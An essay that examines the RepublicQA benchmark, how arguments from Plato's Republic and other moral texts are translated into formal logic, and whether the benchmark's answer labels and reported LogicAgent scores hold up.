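Plato needs both claims. If some honest people have disordered souls, he hasn't shown that honesty makes them happier. If some people with well-ordered souls commit fraud, they may be unjust and happy, as Thrasymachus said was possible.

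Plato does address the risk of a happy fraudster. In Book IV, Socrates and Glaucon agree that a man with a well-ordered soul would be the last person to embezzle a deposit or rob a temple. But they agree on this quickly, and Sachs wanted an argument. Defenders can find the start of one in Book VI, where Socrates says that a strong desire for learning weakens a person's other desires, like water diverted into a channel. Someone like that has little reason to steal. *Minding the Gap* also discusses a 2004 article by Eric Brown that tries to show why people with well-ordered souls would be just in the ordinary sense.

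It is harder to show that every honest person has a well-ordered soul. McAleer describes Cephalus as decent but not very reflective, which is a problem because Plato's well-ordered soul is ruled by reason. The best reply is probably that Plato doesn't need this claim. Glaucon asks what justice does by itself in the soul of the person who has it, so he may not be asking about people who merely behave well.

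Some readers go further and deny that the *Republic* contains two conceptions of justice. They think Polemarchus and the others have confused ideas about justice, and Socrates corrects them. Chemists did something similar when they discovered what water is made of, and they were still talking about water. This reading would remove the ambiguity. But while chemists could check that their theory was about the water in rivers, Plato would still have to show that an ordered soul is what people had been calling justice, which is difficult if a person can have one without the other.

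The dispute affects how an item writer should label the argument. If the item uses a single predicate, Just, the conclusion that just people are happier follows immediately from the claim about well-ordered souls, and the label is True. If it uses two unconnected predicates, the label is Uncertain. Scholars have disagreed for more than sixty years about which reading is right, so logic alone does not settle the label.

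### Who is speaking?

Plato never speaks in the *Republic*. At 445c Socrates says that virtue has one form and evil has countless forms. *Literary Practice, Modality, and Distance*, a chapter on the dialogue's literary form, classes this as a statement made in the text rather than a thesis that Plato asserts. Commentators often write "Plato thinks" before such statements, and the chapter argues that they need a reason to do so.

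McAleer distinguishes Plato from Socrates only where it helps, for example when Socrates seems to reason badly. This is practical, but it tends to attribute the good arguments to Plato and the bad ones to Socrates.

Readers can't always tell what Socrates believes. He calls the poet Simonides "a wise and inspired man" shortly before arguing against a definition that Polemarchus attributes to the poet. Scholars disagree about whether Socrates is ironic when he says he lacks knowledge of the virtues. Kraut thinks he is sincere.

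In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, the speakers attribute a definition of justice to different people. Cephalus hands the argument over to his heir, Polemarchus, who says that, according to Simonides, it is just to give each person his due. When Socrates questions him, Polemarchus explains that this means doing good to friends and harm to enemies. After refuting this, Socrates proposes that the two of them fight anyone who says Simonides held such a view, and suggests that it really came from Xerxes or some other rich man with a high opinion of his own power. A benchmark writer who wanted a premise about what Simonides believed would get opposite answers from the beginning and end of the conversation.

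The revised RepublicQA adds Aristotle's treatises as sources, which are easier in one respect because Aristotle writes in his own voice. His ethical arguments often start from reputable opinions, those held by most people or by the wise. *Plato's Philosopher*, in the London Review of Books, describes the usual contrast, in which Aristotle treats widely shared moral views as generally true, while Plato supposedly distrusts any method that merely adjusts our opinions to one another.

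The contrast may be weaker for the Socrates of the early dialogues. Another of Vlastos's critics, Polansky, argues that Socrates relies on reputable opinions too. This fits with Xenophon's remark that Socrates argued from the most generally accepted opinions.

Treatises also contain claims that their author doesn't accept. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reports the common view that people sometimes do what they know to be wrong, and Socrates' view that nobody does. He discusses both before giving his own answer. An item writer who copied both views into one context would create another inconsistent set of premises.

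### Choosing the premises

Anyone writing an item from a dialogue must decide whose claims to use and from what point in the conversation. For example, the table shows the correct label for the statement "It is sometimes just to harm people who do no injustice," given what Polemarchus accepts at each of three points within about two pages.

| Passage | What Polemarchus accepts | Label |
|---|---|---|
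| 334c–d | It is just to harm one's enemies. A man's enemies are the people who seem bad to him. Some of them are really good, and good people do no injustice. | True |
| 335a–b | It is just to harm one's enemies. Enemies both seem bad and are bad. | Uncertain |
| 335d–e | It is never just to harm anyone. | False |

The middle label is Uncertain because the premises don't cover harming anyone who isn't an enemy and don't establish whether every bad person commits injustice. Polemarchus changes his definition of an enemy because he can't accept a consequence of the old one. All three labels are correct for their premises, but a reader who saw only one of the items could easily take it for the *Republic*'s view of harming the innocent.

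A writer can also combine claims from different points in a dialogue. One RepublicQA context that Zhang and colleagues print begins with the premise that justice involves doing good to friends and avoiding harm to innocent people. No speaker in Book I puts forward quite this view. The part about friends comes from Polemarchus' definition, and the part about innocent people resembles his objection when Socrates draws out the definition's consequences. The premise is more sensible than Polemarchus' original definition, but it leaves out harming enemies, the part Socrates spends most of his effort refuting.

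The premise "Polemarchus agrees that the just man is good at guarding money" doesn't entail that the just man is good at guarding money, because people can agree to false things. If all the premises are reports like this one, a model could draw conclusions about what Polemarchus said, but not about justice.

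## What is lost when a moral argument becomes formal premises?

Once an item writer has chosen the premises, LogicAgent uses a language model to translate them into logic. Zhang and colleagues print the model's instructions. The model must turn moral words, roles and relations into predicates that apply directly to people, actions or objects, and it must never put one predicate inside another. It must translate "most" and "typically" as ∀, "for all". LogicAgent's score drops when it is given only the formulas, which suggests that the formulas leave something out.

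One difficulty is what the word "just" applies to. The translation instructions apply it to actions. But in the prompt for the semiotic square, "Repayment of debt is always just" becomes

∀x ((Debt(x) ∧ Repaid(x)) → Just(x))

which means that every repaid debt is just. In a worked example, "All who repay debts are just" becomes a formula about people. Nothing in first-order logic connects just actions with just people, so if the premises concern one and the statement concerns the other, the label is Uncertain. Plato thought the connection needed explaining. In Book IV of the *Republic*, Socrates places justice in the soul and then calls an action just if it preserves the soul's order.

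### Debts that nobody repays

Zhang and colleagues translate "Debt repayment is a moral obligation" as

∀a ∀x (Repay(a, x) → MoralObligation(a))

or: for every action a and every x, if a repays x, then a is a moral obligation.

Suppose Callias borrows money and never pays it back. We would conclude from the English sentence that he has neglected an obligation. The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it only covers repayments that happen, and Callias hasn't made one. If nobody in a city ever repaid anything, the formula would be true there, but so would the formula that no repayment is obligatory.

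We could let the variable a range over possible actions as well as actual ones, and add a predicate for the actions that somebody performs. This would describe Callias's failing as an obligatory action he hasn't performed, but it would also give him too many obligations. He could repay the loan in silver today or in gold tomorrow, and the formula would make both obligatory, so he would have to pay twice. He is obliged only to repay the loan in some way or other. To express this, "it is obligatory that" has to apply to a whole sentence, such as "Callias repays the loan". First-order logic has no such expression, and the ban on nesting stops the model from constructing one.

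### Benefiting every friend

"Justice requires helping friends and avoiding harm to innocents" becomes

∀a (Just(a) → (∀y (Friend(y) → Beneficial(a, y)) ∧ ∀z (Innocent(z) → ¬Harm(a, z))))

The part about innocent people is fine, because a ban on harming them does cover every action and every innocent person, which is what "for all" means. The part about friends means that every just action benefits every friend. Friend(y) doesn't specify whose friend y is, so it covers anyone who is a friend of anybody. If Callias repays Simon, and this does nothing for Simon's friend Nicias, the premise implies that the repayment isn't just. It also implies that if no single action benefits every friend in the city, no action there is just.

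Kant called helping others an imperfect duty because it leaves us some choice about when and whom to help. An item writer could bring the formula closer to the English sentence by restricting it to the agent's own friends, then to those who need help, then to those the agent is able to help. But with each restriction, the writer decides a moral question that the English sentence leaves open.

The formula also gives necessary conditions for an action to be just, but no sufficient ones. If all the premises about justice in an item have this form, they would be true even if no action were just, so they can't entail that a particular action is just. In such an item, the correct label for "Callias's repayment is just" could be False or Uncertain, but not True.

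### When "typically" becomes "always"

Much of everyday morality consists of defeasible rules, which typically hold but allow exceptions. Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proved in 1981 that first-order logic can't express "most", so a translator has to use something else. The RepublicQA instruction is to use "for all", which allows no exceptions.

Take the premises "Helping friends is typically just" and "Callias helped a friend rob a temple, which was not just." In English, they are perfectly consistent. Let t stand for Callias's action and Q for any sentence whatever:

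1. ∀a (HelpsFriend(a) → Just(a)), the translation of "Helping friends is typically just".
2. HelpsFriend(t) ∧ ¬Just(t), the exception.
3. Just(t), from 1 and the first half of 2.
4. Just(t) ∨ Q, from 3, since "A or B" is true whenever A is.
5. Q, from 4 and the second half of 2, which rules out Just(t).

The word "typically" allows a generalization to have counterexamples. If the formal premise drops that word and becomes universal, a single counterexample contradicts it. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, including both "Callias is a horse" and "Callias is not a horse," so every statement counts as both True and False.

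We can avoid the contradiction by writing "Every ordinary act of helping a friend is just." The temple robbery then shows only that some acts of helping a friend aren't ordinary. RepublicQA's weapon context similarly limits its premise about returning borrowed money to ordinary circumstances. Suppose Callias helped a friend move house. Most people would conclude that this was just, but the new premise doesn't entail it, because we haven't been told that the occasion was ordinary. The label is therefore Uncertain. To apply the premise, we would first have to rule out every exception.

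### Reasons as defaults

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, is an attempt to keep such rules usable. A default lets us draw a conclusion unless something else we accept contradicts it. With the default "If someone helps a friend, conclude that the action is just," we can conclude that Callias acted justly when he helped with the move. We can't conclude the same about the temple because we already accept the opposite.

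The philosopher John Horty turned this into a theory of moral reasons in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), a paper that he later expanded into a book. For Socrates' example of the borrowed weapon, we could use two defaults:

- If you have borrowed something, return it.
- If returning something would enable harm, keep it.

When a friend asks for his money back, only the rule about borrowing applies. When he has lost his mind and asks for his weapon back, the rule about harm also applies, and the two rules conflict. Horty resolves the conflict by ranking them. If the rule about harm ranks higher, you should keep the weapon. You still have a reason to return it, because you borrowed it, but a stronger reason defeats that one.

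If we leave the defaults unranked, we can apply them consistently in two ways, one ending with "return it" and the other with "keep it". The review of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two ways to derive an "ought" from these outcomes, corresponding roughly to credulous and sceptical reasoning. A credulous reasoner accepts an "ought" if at least one outcome supports it, and so concludes both that you ought to return the weapon and that you ought to keep it. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what both outcomes support, and so concludes neither. The statement "You ought to return the weapon" would therefore be labelled True under credulous reasoning and Uncertain under sceptical reasoning.

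Horty also discusses cases where a reason disappears without being outweighed. In an example of Jonathan Dancy's, you borrow a book and then discover that the lender had stolen it from a library. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but here it seems to be no reason at all. Dancy took such cases to show that morality doesn't consist of general principles. Horty replies that default logic can handle these cases even though it consists of general rules, because one rule can switch another off.

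That seems a good reply, but default logic would be an awkward basis for a benchmark. Its conclusions are defeasible, so a new fact could change the right label. Someone also has to decide which reasons rank higher, and that is often the moral question we wanted to answer. Automatic checking is harder too. Before applying a default, a program must confirm that nothing else contradicts the conclusion, and no program can do this in every case when the premises are in first-order logic.

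### The logic of "ought"

Callias's unpaid loan needs a different addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes deontic logic as the branch of symbolic logic most concerned with how notions such as "obligatory", "permitted" and "ought" affect what follows from what. Deontic logic adds an operator, O, that applies to whole sentences. If r stands for "Callias repays the loan", then Or means that he ought to repay it, and Or ∧ ¬r means that he ought to repay it but doesn't, which we couldn't express before.

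Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known version of deontic logic, includes two principles that matter here. The first is that if it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case. The second is that p and not-p never both ought to be the case.

The case of the borrowed weapon is a problem for the second principle. We ought to return the weapon because we borrowed it, but we also ought not to return it because doing so would be dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists "Plato's Dilemma" among the standard puzzles about conflicting obligations.

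Roderick Chisholm found a puzzle in 1963 that doesn't depend on a moral conflict at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version about a promise. On Monday, you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. Let k mean that you keep the promise and a that you apologise on Saturday:

1. You ought to keep your promise: Ok
2. It ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise: O(k → ¬a)
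3. If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise: ¬k → Oa
4. You don't keep it: ¬k

People often break promises and owe apologies, so these premises should be consistent. But 1 and 2 entail O¬a (you ought not to apologise), and 3 and 4 entail Oa (you ought to apologise). Standard Deontic Logic does not allow both, so the premises are inconsistent and every sentence follows from them.

The obvious repairs don't work well. If we gave up the principle that obligations never conflict, the logic would still produce a conflict that isn't in the story. Worse, in any logic of this family, a single conflict makes everything obligatory. If you ought to apologise and ought not to, then you ought to both apologise and not apologise, which is a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, and whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory.

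We could instead give sentences 2 and 3 the same form, but neither way of doing so seems to capture what we meant. If we rewrite 2 as k → O¬a, it follows from 4 alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. If we rewrite 3 as O(¬k → a), it follows from 1 alone, and so does "It ought to be that if you break your promise, you burn down her house."

José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a more elaborate solution in 2002. They attach a condition to each obligation, so that O(a/¬k) means roughly that you ought to apologise once it is settled that you won't keep the promise. They also separate ideal obligations from actual ones, so you have an ideal obligation to keep the promise and not apologise, and an actual obligation to apologise. These no longer contradict each other because they use different operators.

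The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings in this story, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation is supposed to guide what you do. It can't be both, since one requires you to apologise and the other requires you to keep the promise without apologising. The entry suggests that both obligations may be of the same kind but hold at different times, which sounds right for promises. Either way, an item writer would have to commit to a theory of obligation before labelling an item based on the story.

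### Can moral sentences entail anything?

In the 1930s, the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen asked how there could be a logic of commands. Validity is defined in terms of truth, but "Keep your promises" is neither true nor false. Yet "Keep your promise to Simon" seems to follow from it, given that you made Simon a promise. Jørgensen's dilemma is that either commands can't be premises or validity isn't just about truth.

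Some philosophers reply that we should reason about descriptions of rules. "Under Athenian law, debtors must repay" is true or false, so it can be a premise, but a conclusion about Athenian law doesn't tell anyone what to do. Others call an inference from one command to another valid if nobody could obey the first without obeying the second. Oddly, "Post the letter" would then entail "Post the letter or burn it," because anyone who obeys the first command also obeys the second.

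RepublicQA's premises are statements, but some philosophers think that moral statements resemble commands more than they appear to. Expressivists hold that someone who calls lying wrong is expressing disapproval of lying and not describing a fact about it. In the 1960s, Peter Geach used a point he found in Gottlob Frege to object to this view. His argument, now called the Frege-Geach problem, concerns inferences such as:

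- If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
- Lying is wrong.
- Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

A person can accept the "if" sentence without disapproving of lying. So "lying is wrong" can't express disapproval in that sentence, though expressivists say it does in the second premise. The argument is plainly valid, but if "lying is wrong" changes meaning between the premises, it should be invalid, like an argument that uses "bank" for a riverbank and then for a lender.

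Simon Blackburn replied that the "if" sentence expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying but not of getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion would therefore disapprove of their own combination of attitudes. Critics answered that this would be a moral failing, not a contradiction. Allan Gibbard later proposed that a moral claim rules out certain combinations of facts and norms, and that an argument is valid if every combination that fits its premises also fits its conclusion. This restores ordinary logic, but critics still ask what makes two attitudes inconsistent.

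The gold labels are probably correct whichever side is right, because nearly everyone in this debate agrees that Geach's argument is valid and disagrees about why.

### Premises that nobody states

The translation rules apply to the premises stated in the text, but most arguments in ordinary prose also depend on unstated ones. One example is the last argument of Book I of Plato's *Republic* (352d–354a), in which Socrates tries to convince Thrasymachus that just people are happy.

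Socrates defines a thing's function as the work that only it can do, or that it does best. Eyes see, and a pruning knife cuts vines better than a dagger would. Each thing with a function also has a virtue, which it needs in order to work well. The soul's function includes ruling, deliberating and living. The argument then runs:

1. A soul that has its virtue does its work well.
2. Justice is the virtue of the soul.
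3. Living is part of the soul's work.
4. So the just person lives well. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. Whoever lives well is happy.
6. So the just person is happy. (From 4 and 5)

This argument looks valid as long as "lives well" means the same in 4 and 5. But in 4 it means doing the soul's work well, and in 5 it seems to mean having a good life. A sharp pruning knife does its work well, but that benefits the gardener, not the knife. Socrates needs a further premise, that people whose souls work well have good lives.

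Premise 2 is also doubtful. In Book IV, a city and a soul each have several virtues, including wisdom and courage, so justice alone might not be enough for a soul to work well. Socrates admits a few lines after the argument that he can't know whether justice is a virtue until he knows what it is.

Adding the missing premise makes the argument valid, but we can do that for any argument. If the premises are P₁ to Pₙ and the conclusion is C, we simply add

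(P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ) → C

and C follows. Even "Eyes see, therefore just people are happy" becomes valid if we add "If eyes see, just people are happy." What matters is whether the added premise is one that Socrates could defend and Thrasymachus ought to accept, and logic can't answer that.

The label depends on which premise the writer adds. With the premise about good lives, "The just person is happy" is True. It is Uncertain if the writer separates the two meanings of "lives well" and adds nothing. Thrasymachus would instead add his observation from earlier in Book I that just people pay more tax and come off worse in business partnerships. If we also assume that people who come off worse are less happy, "Just people are happier than unjust people" is False.

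Everyday arguments have this flexibility too. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) studied arguments from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. One reader argued that declawing cats should be illegal because they need their claws for defence and instinct. The unstated premise might be that most house cats face enemies. If we assume instead that most don't, the same reason supports keeping declawing legal. Crowd workers wrote opposing premises of this kind, producing 1,970 usable pairs. The researchers kept only arguments where this reversal worked, so the figure doesn't show how common such arguments are. Still, when earlier researchers asked annotators to write down whatever was missing, the answers varied greatly.

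Habernal and colleagues also point out that most everyday arguments aren't meant to be deductive. A person who argues that cats need their claws may only want to make a ban on declawing more plausible. To make this argument valid, we have to add a much stronger premise, perhaps that any procedure that removes something an animal needs should be illegal. That premise would also ban a good deal of necessary surgery, but if we rejected the argument for that reason, we would be refuting something the person never claimed.

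A similar choice arises in LogicAgent's planning step, where the language model may look for implicit relations in an item's "discourse background." One model could therefore add the premise about good lives while another uses only the text. Both could then reason correctly and give different answers.

### A machine-checked proof about rights

Although formalising a moral argument can lose some of what it contains, it can also reveal unstated premises, as it did when David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth.

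Gewirth wanted to show that anyone who acts at all must accept, on pain of contradiction, that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, follow a standard summary of his argument, whose main steps are:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
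2. That purpose is good, at least in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

First-order logic is poorly suited to this argument, which involves obligation, possibility, purposes in general and the word "I". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore used a more expressive language, higher-order logic, to define a richer system based on Carmo and Jones's logic of obligation. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. An ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. Another program found a small model in which all the axioms are true, so the proof doesn't depend on a contradiction like the one about the temple robbery.

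To make the argument valid, they had to add or change several things:

- **Goodness.** If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and it is possible, then it ought to come about.
- **Interference.** Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs isn't actually possible.
- **Ought and can.** The familiar principle "ought implies can" becomes "ought implies ought to can": if something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
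- **Necessity.** The conclusion holds in every context in which an agent might reason about it, which is weaker than being true in every possible world. "I am here now" is a standard example of the difference. It is true whenever anybody says it, though the speaker could have been somewhere else.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formalisation of Gewirth's argument showed that one could state a complicated ethical theory precisely enough for a machine to check, without reducing it to a few crude rules. Anyone who rejects the conclusion now has to reject a specific axiom or definition, or object to the logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they found in the original argument as minor, and they don't claim to have shown that Gewirth was right.

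Calling the axiom about goodness "minor" may understate its importance, though. Gewirth says that he starts from purely logical considerations, with no moral assumptions, but this axiom takes us from what an agent must value to what ought to happen. Many of his critics reject the argument at this step. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, objected in 1981 that needing something is very different from having a right to it. A critic of this kind can accept that the conclusion follows from the premises while rejecting the axiom.

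The axiom about interference is an "if and only if", so it also implies, oddly, that whenever an earthquake makes somebody's well-being impossible, some individual must have interfered with that person's well-being. This might be easy to repair, but a reader of Gewirth's prose would never have had to think about it.

### Automating Kant

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, used the same proof assistant and the same logic of obligation to formalize Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which requires you to act only on principles that you could also will everyone to follow. Singh represents a principle, or maxim, as a circumstance, an action and a goal, as in "When I am short of money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy cash." A maxim is forbidden if it would fail to achieve its goal once everyone adopted it.

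In the proof that lying is wrong, a lie by definition achieves its goal only if somebody believes it. The proof also needs the assumption that if everyone utters the same falsehood, nobody will believe it. The lie would therefore fail if everyone adopted the liar's maxim, so the maxim is forbidden. Joking is permissible because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it.

Singh regards the assumption as uncontroversial common sense about trust. The assumption may be even safer than that, because Singh's definition of lying requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. If everyone lies about the same thing, everyone already knows it is false, so no one can be deceived. But then the proof has little to do with trust, which was supposed to explain why lying is wrong.

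In Kant's most notorious example, a murderer comes to your door and asks where his victim is. Singh follows Christine Korsgaard's argument that lying to him is permissible because he is concealing his intentions, so you are only lying to a liar. The formal version includes several assumptions about what the murderer believes. Isabelle confirms that the lie is permissible, but without using Korsgaard's explanation. According to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use the assumptions about the murderer's beliefs, which are too weak to produce a prohibition.

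Singh's project did show something new about Kant's rule. She found that the rule leads to a contradiction unless it excludes maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast," where the circumstances already include the action and the goal. She argues that excluding them makes philosophical sense because such maxims couldn't guide anyone's action. She also wrote eight tests based on what philosophers expect of a Kantian theory. Her version passed all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic alone passed none. Her version's score is weaker evidence than it seems because she used the tests while developing it.

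Deciding what the maxim is comes before any of this, and it is the hardest part. In one of Singh's examples, a man named John Doe adopts the maxim of lying for money whenever his name is John Doe. The maxim passes Kant's test because hardly anyone else has that name. We know that the name is irrelevant, but that knowledge isn't in the program. In another example, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Somebody must first decide whether the hospital belongs in the maxim. Singh leaves open the problem of how to translate real situations into maxims.

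### Lean and Pensatura

Mathematicians have recently run into a version of the translation problem. Many of them use Lean, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle, and AI systems now write much of the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. The post calls such code an important signal, but says readers need to run some tests first if an AI wrote it.

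Lean proofs have the same limitation as the formal version of Gewirth's argument. As Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, a Lean certificate means that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the formal statement means what its author thinks it means. A Lean proof can therefore be correct and still leave the written argument unchecked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and concluded that the two don't correspond. Translations of moral arguments are harder to check than those in mathematics, because there is no agreed definition of a term like justice to compare them with.

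The philosophers Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are trying to use Lean for philosophy. Their system, Pensatura, coordinates AI tasks that look up sources, construct arguments and consider objections. So far it is limited to philosophical questions about AI research. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026), Clay reports a working prototype that uses Lean to check the arguments it formalises and has tools for estimating probabilities.

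Some of Pensatura's features look well suited to the problems with Socrates' argument about happiness. Each argument lists its premises and makes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and users can challenge that claim as well as the premises. An argument that only makes its conclusion likely can therefore stay as it is, without an extra premise to make it valid. The system also records which improvements to an argument are not the original author's, and it keeps rival interpretations of a text, whereas an entailment item has room for only one interpretation and one label.

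Justin Weinberg, who published Clay's post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, finds the experiment interesting but is ambivalent about it. He doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers, and worries about what such a system might one day replace.

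## Do the answer labels record what follows from the premises?

We can show that a True label is wrong by describing a situation in which the premises are true and the statement is false, and that a False label is wrong by describing one in which the premises and the statement are all true. Zhang and colleagues print a few of RepublicQA's items, at least in part, so we can test their labels this way.

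### "All who repay debts are just"

The paper prints only this item's opening premise, that justice involves doing good to friends and avoiding harm to innocent people. LogicAgent's verdict on the item is False.

Suppose Callias and Simon are friends who do each other good and never hurt anyone. Callias borrows money from Simon and repays it, which pleases them both. Both men are just, and nobody else has ever repaid a debt. In this situation, the premise and the statement are both true.

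Now suppose that Callias repays Simon, then robs an innocent stranger, and is not just. The premise is still true, because it applies only to just people. But the statement is false, because Callias has repaid a debt and isn't just. So if this premise were the whole context, the correct label would be Uncertain.

The rest of the context could change the label to False, but only by establishing that somebody repays a debt without being just. More rules about what justice requires wouldn't be enough, because they could all hold in a city where nobody had ever repaid a debt. The statement would be true there because it would have no exceptions.

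Zhang and colleagues' HexLogicAgent paper gives a full context for a similar statement, "All acts of repaying debts are just". This is the weapon example. Its formal premises include the return of a weapon to a mentally unstable owner, and the label False does follow from them.

The English context is weaker than the translation. Its premise is that returning the weapon enables harm *if* the owner has become mentally unstable, but no sentence establishes that any owner has. If everyone who lent out weapons stayed sane, all the English premises could be true and every repayment could be just. The correct label is therefore Uncertain if "all acts" means only the acts that people actually perform. If it also includes acts that somebody might perform, which is probably what Socrates meant, the correct label is False. The translation states the condition as a fact, so its label is the same on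 either reading.

### The just man as a thief

LogicAgent also answered False to "The just man turns out to be a thief". The paper presents this case as an example of robust reasoning, so the gold label is presumably False too. The system's formula for the statement is

∃x (Just(x) ∧ Thief(x))

or: some just man is a thief. For the label to be False, the premises have to entail that no just man is a thief.

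The opening premise is much weaker than this. It is only that some people who have a skill may also be able to do the opposite. Suppose Callias is just, guards money for a living and would be good at stealing it. The premise is true whether or not he steals, but the statement is true if he does and false if neither he nor any other just man ever steals. Many readers will object that a man who steals isn't just. That belief is reasonable, but it is a further premise, and an item writer who relies on it has to put it in the context.

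LogicAgent extracted eleven premises from this context, and the paper prints only one in full, about people who are skilled at striking. Consider how a premise could make the statement false. In a world whose single inhabitant has every property and stands in every relation to himself, so that he is both just and a thief, any premise without a negation is true, whether it begins with "some", "all" or "if". The statement is also true in that world. So False can be correct only if at least one of the eleven premises contains a "not" or something equivalent, as "No just man steals" does, and Plato's own argument contains no such premise.

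LogicAgent withdrew its first verdict, Uncertain, on the grounds that the reasoning had confused ability with criminal behaviour. That is a good reason not to answer True, but it doesn't support False, since a man who could steal may or may not do it. Going by the printed premises alone, Uncertain was right.

### Two definitions of False

LogicAgent's prompts may encourage this mistake. In the planning prompt, a statement is False if the premises entail its negation. The solving prompt adds "or if there are counterexamples".

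"Counterexample" can mean two things. If the premises establish that a certain man repays his debts and is not just, he is a counterexample to "All who repay debts are just". The premises then entail the negation of the statement, so the extra words don't change the correct answer. But logicians also use the word for a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, such as the one where Callias robs a stranger. Every Uncertain item has a counterexample of this kind. A model that applied this second meaning would answer False to every statement the premises don't entail, and would never answer Uncertain.

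HexLogicAgent's errors with DeepSeek-V3.2 lean slightly in this direction. Across all five benchmarks, 15.5 per cent of its errors were False answers to questions labelled Uncertain, and 9.0 per cent were True answers to such questions. That difference could have other causes, and the prompts guide the system, not the annotators. But if the annotators also treated a possible exception as a refutation, the gold labels contain the same mistake, and a system that makes it would gain points.

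### What the scores can tell us

Two or three items can't show how common the problem is. The scores cover the whole benchmark, though they are indirect evidence. The table gives DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | RepublicQA | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.0 | 64.2 | 47.8 | 58.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 66.5 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 60.2 |
| Logic-LM | 37.5 | 69.1 | 77.0 | 74.2 |
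| SymbCoT | 36.0 | 85.3 | 91.3 | 76.0 |
| HexLogicAgent | 81.5 | 87.7 | 95.5 | 82.4 |
| HexLogicAgent, formulas only | 40.0 | 73.5 | 93.3 | 80.2 |

Always answering Uncertain on RepublicQA would score 37.5 per cent (75 of 200 items). Three of the methods in the table score within a few points of that, although they do well on the other benchmarks.

One explanation is that the gold labels record what a thoughtful reader would find plausible, and that few of the True and False labels follow from the premises. A strict reasoner would then answer Uncertain almost every time. But poor translations could produce the same score even if every label were correct. If one formula uses the predicate Repays and the next uses PaysBack, no proof can connect them, and the answer is again Uncertain. A software fault could also produce this score, which would be exactly 37.5 if the solver crashed on every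 item and the program recorded each crash as Uncertain.

Logic-LM's results with other models make the first explanation harder to believe. It scores 70.0 with Qwen2.5-32B and 73.5 with GPT-4o, and the gold labels are the same whichever model translates. If those labels didn't follow from the premises, Logic-LM couldn't prove them from a faithful translation by Qwen2.5-32B either. We would have to suppose that Qwen2.5-32B added the missing premises to its formulas and that DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't. Poor translation has a similar problem as an explanation, since DeepSeek-V3.2 would have to be a far worse translator than an older model, but only on this benchmark. On ProverQA, Logic-LM scores 74.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 62.4 with Qwen2.5-32B.

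A technical failure seems more likely. Logic-LM's scores with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o are within two points of the same models' scores with chain-of-thought prompting. We would expect this if the solver failed on most items and the program then used the model's own answer. The DeepSeek-V3.2 run comes from the later paper, which does not specify what happens when the solver fails. If that version recorded failures as Uncertain, frequent solver failures would explain both the high scores and DeepSeek's low one.

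This doesn't explain the score of SymbCoT, which has no external solver. SymbCoT got 72 answers right (36.0 per cent), but there are 75 Uncertain items, so it can't have answered Uncertain throughout. A flawless strict reasoner would also have scored at least 37.5 per cent, unless some of the Uncertain labels are wrong too. Perhaps the scoring program couldn't read many of SymbCoT's answers.

Such breakdowns seem to have happened in this group's experiments on some benchmarks but not others. When Zhang and colleagues removed the formulas from LogicAgent on Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell to 33.3 per cent on ProofWriter, 34.3 on FOLIO and 49.0 on ProntoQA. A system that gave the same answer every time would do about as well. The same model scores 59.2, 60.3 and 82.0 when it answers the questions without LogicAgent. Removing the formulas shouldn't make a model do worse than it does without any method,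 so part of the program had probably stopped working, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that formulas are critical for symbolic reasoning. On RepublicQA, LogicAgent without formulas still scored 71.0.

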